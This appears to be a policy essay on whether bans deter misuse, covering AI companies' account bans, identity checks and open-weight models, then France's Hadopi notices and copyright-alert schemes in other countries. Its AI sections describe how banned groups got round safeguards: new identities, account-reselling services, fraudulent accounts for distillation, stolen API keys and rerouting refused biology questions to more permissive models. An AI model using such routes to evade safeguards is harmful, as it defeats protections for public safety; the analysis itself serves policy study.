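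Both sides accept that OpenAI flagged the account, had people review it, closed it and did not call the police. They disagree about what the reviewers concluded and who made the final decision. According to a lawsuit for a badly injured 12-year-old, OpenAI's software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", whereas O'Leary wrote that the company saw no credible and imminent planning. These statements may not conflict, because the first phrase could be the name of a category in the software and the second a reviewer's judgement about what the user had written.

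### What the ban could and could not do

The ban ended the shooter's access through one account. It might have done more if returning had been difficult, or if losing the account had made her reconsider. In its April 2026 statement on violence, OpenAI describes banning users as "making clear they have crossed a line", so it sees a ban partly as a message to the user. But losing a chatbot won't deter someone who is already considering murder if a long prison sentence doesn't.

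The ban would have looked successful in OpenAI's records for about eight months, because nobody had connected the user to the other account.

A ban also cuts the company off from information about the user. If the shooter had moved to another company's chatbot, OpenAI would have learned nothing more about her, and the other company would not have known her history. Deciding whether to call the police is therefore more urgent when a company bans someone, because it may never see the evidence again. A company could instead leave a dangerous account open and watch it, but the chatbot might then help with the crime. It is also unclear what the police would have done with a referral eight months before the shooting.

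We can't infer much from the case about how often banned users return. OpenAI found the second account after the police published a name it could look for, and the police almost never publish the names of the other people it bans.

### Organised groups after a ban

Groups that misuse AI for money or on behalf of a government have more reason to return than most individuals, and they can spread their work over many accounts from the start. AI companies describe some of these groups in threat reports, which are public accounts of misuse they found and stopped. Most of these descriptions end with the ban. In *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*, Sophia (2026) summarises a threat report that OpenAI published in February 2026. Those banned included someone linked to Chinese law enforcement who was organising a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, and a group whose dating scam probably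 defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Sophia does not report what any of them did after the ban. Several were using other tools alongside ChatGPT, so losing it may only have slowed them down.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is more useful here because the company tracked a few groups after banning them. In May 2026 one of its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. It banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location, and informed governments and other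 AI companies.

The platform's operator regained access within days and was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities within weeks. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. The researchers continued the chikungunya work, and Claude helped edit their writing about it.

The ban pushed the operator onto new accounts, but it was probably the filter that sent the dangerous questions elsewhere, since the platform had already been passing on requests that Claude would refuse. If so, Anthropic's filter did more than its ban to keep Claude out of the most dangerous part of the research, though the people involved found another source of help.

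The largest cases concern distillation, which means training one AI model on the answers of another. This is normal when a company uses its own models, but Anthropic forbids outsiders to copy Claude this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The developers used commercial services that resell access to Claude, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. OpenAI similarly told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

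All three developers appear again in Anthropic's September account, along with four more. In February, Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, and in September it attributed over 23 million for May to July alone. Its figure for DeepSeek rose from about 150,000 to over 12 million, with the later figure covering only two weeks of July. These increases don't prove that the bans had no effect, because Anthropic may have become better at recognising the traffic and did not specify what period the February figures cover. But if its attributions are right, neither the bans nor the public accusation made these companies stop.

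Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models, had two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

The figures for Alibaba also suggest that a company can miss much of an operation while it is under way. Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba collected nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. In September, Anthropic put the total for May to July at over 151 million, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Even if every day in July had matched that peak, July would account for only about 93 million. That leaves at least 58 million for May and June, twice the earlier figure for April to June. Unless the two counts define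 the campaign differently, Anthropic linked much of the traffic to Alibaba only later.

Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but stopped after Fable's safeguards made the results less useful. Its employees then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because they considered the safeguards there weaker. Anthropic does not credit any ban with ending the attempt on Fable.

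In a similar case, a researcher was using Claude to plan work on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked the researcher from using its stronger models, and the two weaker ones provided what the company considers limited, mostly clerical help. Moving to another model is less worrying when that model is worse at the task.

Bans are even less suited to misuse through stolen accounts. An API key is a code that lets a program use a customer's account, and criminals steal these keys in large numbers. Anthropic describes one French-speaking hacker who attacked political parties and media organisations for a month using only other people's keys. Closing the account punishes the victim of the theft, and the thief moves on to another key.

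Published cases in which a ban clearly ended the activity are hard to find. Anthropic removed an account belonging to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, and did not report that the agency came back. The agency might have stopped, switched to another chatbot or returned unnoticed. Anthropic also chooses cases that are notable or new, which probably favours determined groups. A small-time scammer may well give up after one ban without appearing in any report.

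### Making a ban harder to escape

A company can try to connect a new account to a banned one. In the distillation cases, Anthropic looked at shared payment methods, network addresses and coordinated timing. It now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts and acts against all of them together, which at least forces the organisation to replace more accounts at once.

Linking new accounts to banned ones works less well for individuals because there is less to compare, and even a small error rate produces many false matches. Suppose a million people open accounts in a month and 1,000 of them are returning after a ban. A system that catches 90% of the returning users and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 900 people correctly and about 5,000 by mistake, so roughly 85% of the people flagged would be innocent. Some of them would share a computer or an internet connection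 with a banned person, as relatives and students often do. A match is therefore a better reason to ask for more proof than to close an account immediately. The company also has to keep information about banned people for as long as it wants to recognise them.

Anthropic began requiring identity checks from some Claude users in April 2026 and updated its privacy policy in July to cover them, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Users may face a check when they try to use certain features, or when Anthropic sees signs that someone is reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

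According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also provide their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic does not copy them, but it can look at the records when necessary, such as to review an appeal. It promises not to train its models on the data, and to share it beyond its fraud prevention partners only when the law requires it.

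ID checks make it harder for banned users to return, since a new passport is harder to get than a new email address. However, Anthropic has not explained whether it compares a new user's ID with the IDs of people it has banned. Without that comparison, a banned person could pass the check with their own passport. Organised groups can also use other people's documents, and Anthropic describes a criminal group that passed the identity checks of marketplaces and exchanges in bulk.

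The check also burdens users who have done nothing wrong. The facial data counts as biometric information, and a person can't replace their face after a leak as they can a password. Some users worried about how their data would be stored as soon as Anthropic announced the plan, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Others will have no suitable document. Anthropic does not accept expired IDs, driving licences stored on a phone or temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a new passport could lose access without breaking a rule. They can try again with another document or contact support.

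Anthropic uses a more private method to check that users are adults. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the provider, Yoti, deletes the images once it has checked the person's age, and that Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. But this method can't enforce a ban, because recognising a banned user requires the company or its contractor to keep something that identifies them.

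OpenAI could have linked the two accounts in the Tumbler Ridge case if it had asked for ID on both and kept a record. But it would probably have had to ask all of its hundreds of millions of users, because there is little in a new account to show that its owner is dangerous. Selective checks like Anthropic's would have helped only if something else had raised suspicion first.

Anthropic also shares technical signs of misuse with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In one case, an app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps whose users were mostly talking to Claude without knowing it. The studio used other companies' models for smaller jobs, such as suggesting replies and making profile pictures. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts and passed details to those companies and to Apple and Google, which run the app stores. That made it harder for the studio to move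 the work to a supplier it already used.

Sharing information about banned users works best against groups with recognisable websites, servers or payment methods. To stop an individual, the companies would probably have to share names or ID numbers, and a mistaken ban would then apply on every service that used the shared list. Many of the people whose bans Anthropic later reversed might also have lost access to ChatGPT or Gemini, and an appeal to Anthropic would not necessarily have restored it. Being on the list could also reveal that a person had discussed something sensitive with a chatbot, such as violence or a sexual fantasy, even if they had committed no crime.

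### Models that need no account

All these measures depend on the user needing a company's permission. Users of open-weight models don't need it, because the developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a suitable computer can download such a model and run it privately. The developer has no account to close and can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A user can also retrain the model to refuse less.

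In Becker's terms, open-weight models lower the penalty f. The penalty for losing an account is the difference between what it was worth to the user and what the best substitute is worth, plus the trouble of switching. Suppose a fraudster values a chatbot at $100 a month and a free downloadable model at $90. A banned fraudster then loses $10 a month in value and perhaps an afternoon of setting up, even if the company is certain to catch them. For a phishing email, the free model may be just as good and the loss close to zero. For advanced hacking the gap could be much larger, so the threat of a ban should be a stronger deterrent for people who need the strongest models.

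After being banned, the operator of the biology platform went to some trouble to regain access to Claude even though other models were available, which suggests that users valued Claude more than the alternatives. But the operator used those other models for the questions Claude would not answer. Anthropic has not said whether they were open-weight models.

Distillation could narrow the gap further. Anthropic argues that copies made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger multiplies if their makers release them openly. It also found in its own research that a model trained on copied answers can gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when those answers contain little about either subject. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it competes with the companies it accuses, but that doesn't make its concern about safeguards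 wrong.

Not every banned user will download a model. Many people use chatbots because they are convenient, and running a capable model at home takes some skill and often expensive hardware. Other companies offer open-weight models online, which is easier, but they can close a user's account too. The shooter in Tumbler Ridge opened a second ChatGPT account, which was probably the easiest thing to do. If a company made that very hard, some people like her would give up and others would move to a model on their own computer, where no filter would flag their conversations to a reviewer who could call the police.

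## France's three-step notices against illegal file sharing

France has been sending warnings about illegal file sharing since 2010, long enough for economists to study the results. As with the AI companies' rules, the first step is an email with no penalty, repeat violations bring heavier responses, and people can carry on by switching to a method that nobody monitors, much as a banned chatbot user can download an open-weight model. But a public agency sends the French notices, and the last step is a fine instead of a closed account.

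The law is known as Hadopi, after the agency it created (Haute Autorité pour la diffusion des œuvres et la protection des droits sur internet). The economists Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) describe its slow start in *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*. Parliament approved the law in May 2009, but a month later the Constitutional Council, which checks whether laws comply with the constitution, rejected the main part. Parliament rewrote it so that only a judge could punish people at the third step, and the Council accepted that version in October. The agency sent its first notices in September 2010.

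### How the ladder works

The notices cover only peer-to-peer networks, where people copy files directly from each other's computers. Anyone who joins an exchange can see the internet (IP) addresses of the other computers. Organisations that represent film and music companies use this to record the addresses from which people share protected works, and pass the addresses to the agency. An address does not reveal a name, so the agency asks the internet provider which subscriber was using it.

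The subscriber may not be the person who shared the film. French law requires people with an internet connection to make sure that nobody uses it for piracy, so the agency can warn a parent whose child downloaded something, or someone whose neighbour uses their unprotected wifi. The agency therefore doesn't have to find out who used the connection.

The table shows the steps. The time limits come from *Protection des droits d'auteur contre le piratage* (2026), a press release by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The totals cover October 2010 to the end of 2013 and come from *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014).

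| Step | What triggers it | What the subscriber receives | Total by the end of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | A report of illegal sharing from the connection | An email | 2.4 million |
| Second notice | Another report within six months | A letter to sign for, or another notice with proof of delivery | 250,000 |
| Third step | Another report within a year of the second notice | A letter warning of prosecution | Fewer than 1,000, of which 54 led to legal action |

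After the third letter, the subscriber has 15 days to respond and can ask for a hearing. An official at the agency then decides whether to send the case to a prosecutor. The usual charge is gross negligence, which means failing to stop illegal use of the connection despite the warnings. The maximum fine is €1,500 for an individual and €7,500 for an organisation. If investigators identify the person who shared the files, that person can face up to three years in prison and a €300,000 fine for copyright infringement.

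Under the original law, a judge could also suspend the subscriber's internet access for up to a month. The government abolished this penalty, the most controversial one, for negligence cases by decree in July 2013. After that, a subscriber who ignored every notice risked a fine but not suspension.

Hadopi merged with the broadcasting regulator on 1 January 2022 to form Arcom (Szczurek, 2025, *L'Autorité de régulation de la communication audiovisuelle et numérique*, a report for the French Senate). Arcom still sends the notices, but since a court ruling in April 2026 it may match subscribers' names with the works they shared for the first two notices and not the third. This puts the third step in doubt until the government changes the rules.

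### Notices, fines and costs

Arcom considers the notices a success. Its 2025 report to the National Assembly, *Les enjeux et les différents instruments de lutte contre le piratage*, states that at each step, 75% of warned subscribers do not repeat the violation. The number of people using peer-to-peer networks illegally fell from 8.3 million in 2009 to 1.3 million in 2025. Film and music companies sent the agency 2.3 million reports of illegal sharing in 2024, down from more than 14 million in 2018.

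Few people pay a fine. Arcom learned the outcomes of 999 cases in 2024, up from 838 the year before. Nearly half ended in financial penalties, and in the rest prosecutors dropped the case or chose an alternative to prosecution. So roughly 500 people paid in a year with 2.3 million reports, although one person can account for many reports.

Arcom also surveyed people who had received a notice. In 2025, 65% said they had cut down on illegal content, 57% that they had turned to legal services, and half that they had uninstalled their peer-to-peer software. People may well exaggerate how they responded to an official warning. The 39% who said they had secured their wifi and the 33% who said they had set up parental controls are easier to believe, because those steps have less to do with guilt. These subscribers probably acted because they learned something new about their own connection from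 the notice.

The survey also suggests that news of the notices spreads. Of those who received one, 60% talked about it with people they knew, and 17% of the French population had received a notice or knew someone who had. A private email can therefore have some deterrent effect on people who did not receive it, at least when the sender is a government agency. People may be less willing to tell friends that a chatbot company has warned them about a request for a phishing email.

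The scheme's cost is uncertain. Danaher and colleagues cite press reports of about €12 million a year in the early period. Arcom puts its own spending on fighting piracy at around €2.2 million. Szczurek gives a 2025 budget of €7.28 million for protecting creative works, a wider category that includes staff. None of these figures covers the notices alone. Arcom calls the notices expensive, mainly because it has to run the computer system and pay internet providers to identify subscribers.

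### Why few people reach the third step

Few people would reach the final step of a notice system with time limits even if every recipient ignored the notices, so the small numbers that supporters cite don't show that the notices deter people.

Most subscribers can look like successes even if the notices change nobody's behavior. If 100,000 subscribers get a first notice and go on sharing exactly as before, and each has a 2% chance per month of being detected and having the agency act on it, then 11.4% of them (1 − 0.98⁶), or 11,400 people, get a second notice within six months. Over the next twelve months, 21.5% of those people (1 − 0.98¹²), or about 2,500, reach the third step. The other 97.5% of the original group look like successes.

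The result depends heavily on the monthly chance. At 1%, only 0.7% of the group would reach the third step, and at 5% about 12% would. Nobody has published the real figure, but the survey by Arnold and colleagues allows a rough estimate. By May 2012, some 20 months after the first notices, 16.4% of the peer-to-peer users in their sample had received one. If the agency had sent notices at a steady pace, the average user's chance of receiving one would have been a little under 1% a month. People who receive a notice probably share more than the average user, so 2% is a reasonable guess for them.

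By the end of 2013 the agency had sent about one second notice for every ten first notices, close to the 11.4% in the example. That doesn't prove that the notices had no effect, because if the real risk was 4% a month, the same total would mean that many people had stopped.

The same reasoning applies to Arcom's 75%. If warned subscribers changed nothing and had a 4.7% chance each month of coming to the agency's attention again, a quarter of them would do so within six months, and the other three quarters would count as reformed. Over a full year, a monthly chance of 2.4% would produce the same result. Without a comparison group, Arcom's figure, like Facebook's of nearly 80%, is weak evidence that warnings changed behavior.

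Chance alone can't explain how few people reached the third step. In the example, 21.5% of people who ignore a second notice reach it. If all 250,000 recipients had ignored theirs, that would have been more than 50,000 people, but the agency sent fewer than 1,000 third letters. Some of the second notices were too recent to have led to another step, and some people must have stopped. But if a quarter of recipients at each step repeat the violation, as Arcom's figure implies, the agency must have chosen not to escalate most repeat violations. The law allows the agency to escalate a case but doesn't require it to. A subscriber who knew these numbers would have had little reason to fear the third step.

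### Music sales after the law

Danaher and colleagues studied the effect on legal music sales. The four largest record companies (EMI, Sony, Universal and Warner) gave them weekly figures for songs and albums sold on Apple's iTunes store from July 2008 to May 2011. The researchers used a difference-in-differences analysis to compare France with Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

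The study compares sales before and after 30 March 2009, because French Google searches for "Hadopi" first peaked that month, when the National Assembly was debating the bill. French sales had followed the same trend as sales in the other countries until then, but were higher than that trend afterwards. The four companies sold an average of 491,000 songs a week in France, compared with an estimated 401,000 without the law, a difference of 22.5%. Album sales rose by a similar amount, and the study's estimates for songs and albums range from 22% to 25%.

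The rise began more than six months before the law took effect and about a year and a half before the agency sent its first email, so the notices could not have caused it. By the end of the study, nobody had received a third notice or a penalty. The gap between France and the other countries stayed roughly the same over the two years, perhaps narrowing slightly towards the end, and did not visibly widen when the notices began. If the law raised sales, it did so because people had heard about it, through general deterrence or simply publicity.

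The researchers checked whether sales rose most in the genres that people pirate most. Sales of rap and hip hop rose by 30%, rock and pop by 17%, and less pirated genres such as classical and jazz by 7%, as one would expect if pirates had become customers. But the genre data came from only two of the record companies, and the differences between genres could have been due to chance, as could the 30% rise for rap and hip hop.

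A study of one country is also limited because anything else that happened in France in spring 2009 could have raised sales. The researchers ruled out growth in sales of iPhones and other Apple devices as the cause, because those sales had grown about as fast in the other countries. People may also have bought downloads instead of CDs. The study had no comparable data on physical media, which still made up about 80% of French music sales in 2011. The researchers think a switch from CDs is an unlikely explanation, because people who switch to downloads tend to buy single songs, whereas album sales on iTunes rose too.

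The researchers disclose that record companies supplied the data and that the IFPI, their international trade body, paid Brett Danaher for his time presenting the results to it and writing a non-technical version. They state that they did the work independently. These links don't make the numbers wrong, but the sales data are hard to check because the companies do not publish them.

Even if the study is right, the gain was modest. Under its assumptions about prices and smaller labels, iTunes revenue in France rose by €13.8 million a year. About 70% of that, or €9.7 million, went to artists and labels, less than the €12 million the agency reportedly cost. But the estimate covers only music sold on iTunes, so it leaves out any gain for films and television.

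### A survey of 2,000 internet users

In May 2012, Arnold and colleagues used a polling company to survey a representative sample of 2,000 French internet users about what they downloaded and what they knew about the law. Among respondents, 22% used peer-to-peer networks illegally, and 30% used other illegal sources that the agency did not monitor, such as direct-download sites. Many did both, so 37.6% used at least one kind of illegal source.

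Respondents also estimated the chance that the agency would catch someone who downloaded illegally. The average answer was 36%, but about a third of respondents put it below 10%, and a fifth said 50%. While 75% knew that the agency monitored peer-to-peer networks, 68% wrongly thought that it also monitored direct downloads, and 12% wrongly thought that it could detect people swapping films on USB sticks.

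If the law deterred people, those who thought detection likely should have shared less, and they did, but only slightly. A respondent who put the chance of detection ten percentage points higher was about one percentage point less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. But cause and effect could run the other way, because someone who has shared files for years without hearing from the agency will conclude that the risk is low.

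To get round this, the researchers used the mistaken belief about USB sticks as an instrumental variable. People who held it gave higher estimates of the risk in general, but there is no obvious reason for the belief itself to affect whether they use peer-to-peer networks. Any difference in sharing between people who did and did not hold it should therefore come from their different estimates of the risk. The researchers found that the estimated risk had no statistically significant effect on whether people shared files or, in a combined version of the analysis, on how often they did so. They concluded that the law had no substantial deterrent effect.

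That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The corrected estimate was about five times larger than the simple one. It implied that a rise of ten percentage points in perceived risk would reduce peer-to-peer use by about five percentage points, but the true effect could have been anywhere from zero to about twice that. The result is better described as unclear than as evidence of no effect. The study's statistical test also gave no strong evidence that the simple comparison was biased.

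Another of their results points towards deterrence. People who believed that the agency monitored direct downloads were significantly less likely to use them, even after the analysis controlled for age, income, taste for music and other factors. Regular users of direct download sites may have known the law better, but a vague law may also have frightened people away from things it did not cover.

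The survey has other limits. The question about risk did not specify a period, so respondents could have meant the chance of detection within a month or within a lifetime. They also had to admit to illegal behaviour. Only 3.6% of the sample, about 72 people, had received a notice, too few to show how a notice affects the person who gets it. The music study cannot show this either, because it measured total sales.

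### How both studies can be right

Danaher and colleagues found that French people bought noticeably more music after hearing about the law, while Arnold and colleagues found that fear of detection seemed to make little difference to French people's file sharing. Both results could be right, because the studies compared different things. Danaher and colleagues compared France with countries that had no such law, whereas Arnold and colleagues compared French people with each other, and all of them lived under it. If the law made everyone in France a little more cautious, however likely they thought they were to be caught, the effect would appear in the comparison between countries but not in the survey.

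The two studies also measured different behaviour, three years apart. Someone can buy more songs and still share films. In spring 2009, newspapers were giving heavy coverage to a bill that would cut people off from the internet, and nobody knew how strictly the agency would enforce it. By May 2012 the law was familiar, and the agency had sent few third notices, if any. Some people who had been afraid in 2009 may have stopped worrying.

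Arnold and colleagues instead attribute the rise in sales to publicity that taught people about copyright and legal music services, and see no role for fear. Danaher and colleagues admit that they can't separate the effects of education and fear, but note that the agency did not start its own campaigns until mid-2010, more than a year after sales began to rise. If education was responsible, it must have come from the press coverage. If people mostly responded to learning the rule, an AI company might achieve much of the effect with a clear announcement, without escalating warnings and penalties.

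### When better detection makes things worse

Arnold and colleagues designed their survey to test a mathematical model of graduated response. *Digital Piracy under a Graduated Response Policy* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2018), which presents a later version of the model, concludes that raising the chance of detection can increase piracy and that only heavier punishment is sure to reduce it.

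Becker's formula treats an offence as a single decision. On a ladder, people decide again and again, and they enjoy the gains now while the penalty comes later, if at all. The 2014 paper simplifies the French scheme to two steps. The agency sends a warning the first time it detects someone and imposes a fine the second time, after which the person stops sharing. For someone who has already had the warning, the value of carrying on, compared with stopping, is

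(u − pF) / (r + p)

where u is what illegal sharing is worth to them each month beyond the legal alternatives, p is the monthly chance of detection, F is the fine, and r is how heavily they discount the future.

A higher chance of detection, p, increases the expected fine in the numerator, which discourages sharing. But p is also in the denominator, where raising it has the same effect as greater impatience, because a person who expects the agency to stop them soon has less to lose in the future and so less reason to hold back now.

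An example with made-up numbers shows how the second force can be the stronger one. Suppose a warned subscriber is patient, so r is zero. Light sharing is worth €10 a month to them and carries a 1% monthly risk of being caught, so they can expect it to last 100 months and be worth €1,000 in total. Heavy sharing is worth €15 a month but carries a 3% monthly risk, so they can expect it to last about 33 months and be worth €500. Light sharing is the better choice because they can expect to continue for longer before the agency catches them.

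If the agency improves its monitoring and adds ten percentage points to everyone's risk, light sharing lasts about 9 months and brings in €91, while heavy sharing lasts just under 8 months and brings in €115. The subscriber now does better by sharing heavily, since the agency will probably catch them soon anyway.

Raising the fine can't have this perverse effect, because the subscriber pays it once whichever option they choose, which makes both options worse by the same amount. Once the fine exceeds €115, neither option is worth it and they stop altogether. Before the agency improved its monitoring, that would have taken a fine of more than €1,000. Better detection therefore still helps when the fine is large enough, but with a small fine it may only make people hurry.

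It also matters how much the risk rises for each level of sharing. If the agency had instead tripled everyone's risk, to 3% for light sharing and 9% for heavy sharing, light sharing would have remained the better choice. The 2014 version of the model assumed that risks rise proportionally in this way, and concluded that the deterrent force is always stronger.

The model also suggests that the first step of a ladder deters nobody from starting. Because the first detection brings no penalty, anyone who gains from sharing should begin. This fits the survey's finding that people's estimates of the risk had no clear effect on whether they shared at all. After the warning, they should cut back, because the next detection will bring a heavy penalty. More surprisingly, the model predicts that better legal services increase illegal sharing among people who have not yet had a warning, because losing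 the illegal source would matter less to them. Arnold and colleagues could not test this, and in practice many people would presumably switch to the better service.

The model predicts the direction of an effect, not its size, so its results can be consistent with the research on policing and speeding, in which the chance of detection mattered more than the size of the penalty. A heavier fine might reduce piracy only slightly, while better detection might reduce it a lot in most situations and increase it in a few. The model also assumes that people know their risk and that it never changes, so it leaves out anything they might learn from a notice. The Czech drivers slowed down largely because they learned something from a ticket. Nor does the model include the time limits. A French subscriber who waits six months after a first notice before sharing again does not move up to the second step,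 so waiting has a benefit that the formula leaves out.

The flat increase in risk is the more worrying case for AI companies. Someone who expects to lose a free account within days, however carefully they behave, has little reason to hold back in the meantime. Companies also can't easily make the penalty heavier, because the most they can usually take away is access to their own service.

### From file sharing to streaming

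Peer-to-peer use has fallen sharply since 2009, but much of the piracy moved elsewhere. Among French people who consumed content illegally, the share using peer-to-peer networks fell from 73% in 2009 to 18% in 2025, when 80% used streaming sites or direct downloads. The notices cover neither, because people who stream or download a film from a website don't share it with strangers whose computers can record their IP address.

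It is hard to tell how much of this shift the notices caused. Arcom acknowledges that faster connections also played a part. Downloading a film from other users overnight made sense when the internet was slow, but streaming became easier as speeds improved. Separating the two causes would require knowing how far peer-to-peer use fell in similar countries that sent no notices.

The 2012 survey offers a little evidence of displacement. In the full sample, Arnold and colleagues found no sign that people were replacing peer-to-peer networks with sources the agency did not monitor. But among respondents with many friends who pirated, those who used direct downloads were less likely to use peer-to-peer networks. The researchers think that friends pass on knowledge of what the agency can monitor. That is plausible, but a single survey can't show anyone moving from one source to another, and some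 of these people may have preferred direct downloads all along.

If the explanation is right, the notices mainly affected people who did not know the alternatives, and the best-informed pirates easily avoided them. Something similar could happen with AI. A casual user may stop after a warning from ChatGPT, while members of a forum about unrestricted models would know which ones to switch to.

New methods of piracy have kept appearing. In France, 11% of internet users now use illegal internet television services, which resell thousands of channels and films for a small fee. Two thirds of these users started within the past three years. Many pirates also use VPNs, which hide a user's location, to reach blocked sites.

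France has responded by acting against the suppliers, requiring internet providers to block more than 13,000 web addresses since 2022. Arcom reports that the audience of illegal services fell by 35% between 2021 and 2025. It credits the blocking and better legal services, which suggests that it no longer expects notices to achieve most of the reduction in piracy.

In 2025, one in four French internet users still admitted to consuming films, sport or other content illegally. According to Satellifacts' *Arcom : derrière la stabilité de la consommation illégale de contenus sur internet* (2026), the 2026 edition of Arcom's survey found about the same share, and social networks now make access easier.

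## Copyright notices in the United States, Canada, New Zealand, South Korea and Britain

France combined a public agency, free notices and a fine, so its results can't show which of these mattered. Five other countries also set out to warn people about illegal file sharing, but each approach differed from France's in an important way. In the United States, private companies ran the scheme. Canada attached no penalty to its notices, New Zealand let internet providers charge for each one, South Korea suspended accounts, and Britain passed a law but never put it into effect.

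Rebecca Giblin's *Evaluating Graduated Response* (2014) compared most of these schemes as they stood in September 2013. A graduated response is a system of escalating penalties for copyright infringement, so she left out Canada's scheme, which has no penalty. The comparison is rough because the countries also differed in other ways, such as which films and songs people could buy legally.

| Country | Who warned people | Heaviest consequence within the scheme | Dates |
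|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Internet providers, under a private agreement | A slower connection or a temporary restriction | 2013–2017 |
| Canada | Internet providers, by forwarding notices | None, though the rights holder can sue | Voluntary at first, required since 2015 |
| New Zealand | Internet providers, for a fee | A payment of up to NZ$15,000 | From 2011, unused since late 2015 |
| South Korea | Online services, at the request of the state | Suspension of an account for up to six months | From 2009 |
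| Britain | Internet providers | None in practice | Law passed in 2010, emails planned for 2017 |

### The United States: six alerts and a mild penalty

The Copyright Alert System started in February 2013. The trade associations of the American film and music industries had negotiated it with five of the largest internet providers, and the two sides jointly funded a new body, the Center for Copyright Information, to run it. As in France, a contractor watched peer-to-peer networks and reported the IP addresses from which people shared films and songs.

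Customers usually got two alerts that explained the allegation and pointed to legal services. For the third and fourth, they had to confirm, for example on a pop-up page, that they had seen the alert and agree to stop, without admitting anything. The fifth announced a penalty, such as a slower connection. The provider could waive this penalty but had to impose one after a sixth report. A year without a report cleared the customer's record. According to SiliconANGLE (2017), Comcast, one of the five providers, eventually showed customers an alert on every website they visited until they phoned customer service.

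Customers could not contest an alert until the provider threatened a penalty. They then had 14 days to apply and paid $35, which they got back if they won. To avoid a first penalty, they had to show that at least half of their alerts were wrong. Someone whose neighbour had used their wifi could therefore collect four alerts before getting a hearing. If Sherman's theory is right, such treatment could provoke defiance.

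The Copyright Alert System closed in January 2017. In its closing statement, which appears in Next TV's *Center for Copyright Information Sunsets Copyright Alert System*, the centre claimed success in "educating many people" about legal content, but it gave no data to support this. In 2013 the centre had said it was encouraged that early alerts far outnumbered later ones. Any system of escalating alerts produces that pattern, even if nobody changes their behaviour.

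The film studios' trade body, the Motion Picture Association of America, was less satisfied. Steven Fabrizio, its chief lawyer, said that a significant number of users had stopped but that persistent infringers had not. He said Americans had downloaded 981 million films and television programmes over peer-to-peer networks in the previous year, according to PC Gamer's *Internet service providers will no longer send copyright alerts in the US*. That number can't measure the system's effect, because it includes downloads by customers of providers that never joined. These included CenturyLink, Charter, Frontier and Cox, which had its own private system of escalating responses to infringement, as Copyright and Technology's *Copyright Alert System Shuts Down* (2017) and court records show.

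Fabrizio's complaint is plausible, though. The people who reached the sixth alert had ignored five, and next faced only a slower connection or something similar. They may also have done most of the downloading. Suppose 10% of file sharers account for 60% of downloads. If alerts persuade half of the other 90% to stop, the number of file sharers falls by 45%, but downloads fall by only 20%. The same could happen with AI if a few accounts send most of the harmful requests.

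Fabrizio wanted providers to deal with the persistent group under their own policies for repeat infringers, according to TechSpot's *Controversial 'six strikes' Copyright Alert System laid to rest in the US*. But providers earn money from these customers, and one that is stricter than its competitors may lose them. In Ireland, the largest provider, Eircom, agreed to a private ladder to settle a lawsuit by record companies. A High Court judge called it unfair that only Eircom, with about 40% of the market, had to do this, because customers would move to its competitors. Eircom also sent notices to 391 subscribers by mistake because of basic technical errors. An AI company that bans people more readily than its competitors also risks losing customers.

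### Canada: notices without a penalty

Under Canada's notice and notice system, a rights holder sends a notice to the internet provider, which must forward it to the subscriber. Nothing else happens unless the rights holder goes to court. Providers forwarded notices voluntarily for years before the law required it in January 2015, according to Rogers' *You lost me at 'notice of alleged copyright infringement'*.

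Rogers, one of Canada's largest internet providers, told a parliamentary committee that in 2010 it processed 207,000 notices, which went to about 70,000 customers, or 5% of its customer base, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. About a third of them got a second notice, and about a third of that group got a third notice. The law professor Michael Geist (2011), in *Effectiveness of notice and notice*, calls this "solid evidence" that the system is effective against repeat infringement.

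The evidence is weaker than that, for the same reasons as with Facebook's warnings and the French notices. Also, if Rogers counted only notices sent in 2010, households that got their first one in December had little time to get a second.

The same figures suggest that a small group carried on despite the notices. If about 70,000 households got at least one notice, 23,000 at least two and 8,000 at least three, then the first three notices to each household add up to about 101,000. The other 106,000 must have gone to the 8,000 households that had already received three, at about 13 more each. Rogers gave only approximate numbers, and a household can set off several notices by sharing one popular film for weeks. Still, it looks as if roughly one in nine of the households that got a notice received well over half of the total.

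Canada's system had no penalty, yet two thirds of the households got no second notice, not far below Arcom's 75% and Facebook's nearly 80%. The periods and the chances of detection differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the three systems. But a low repeat rate is poor evidence that a threat is working if a system without a penalty gets a result this close to the others.

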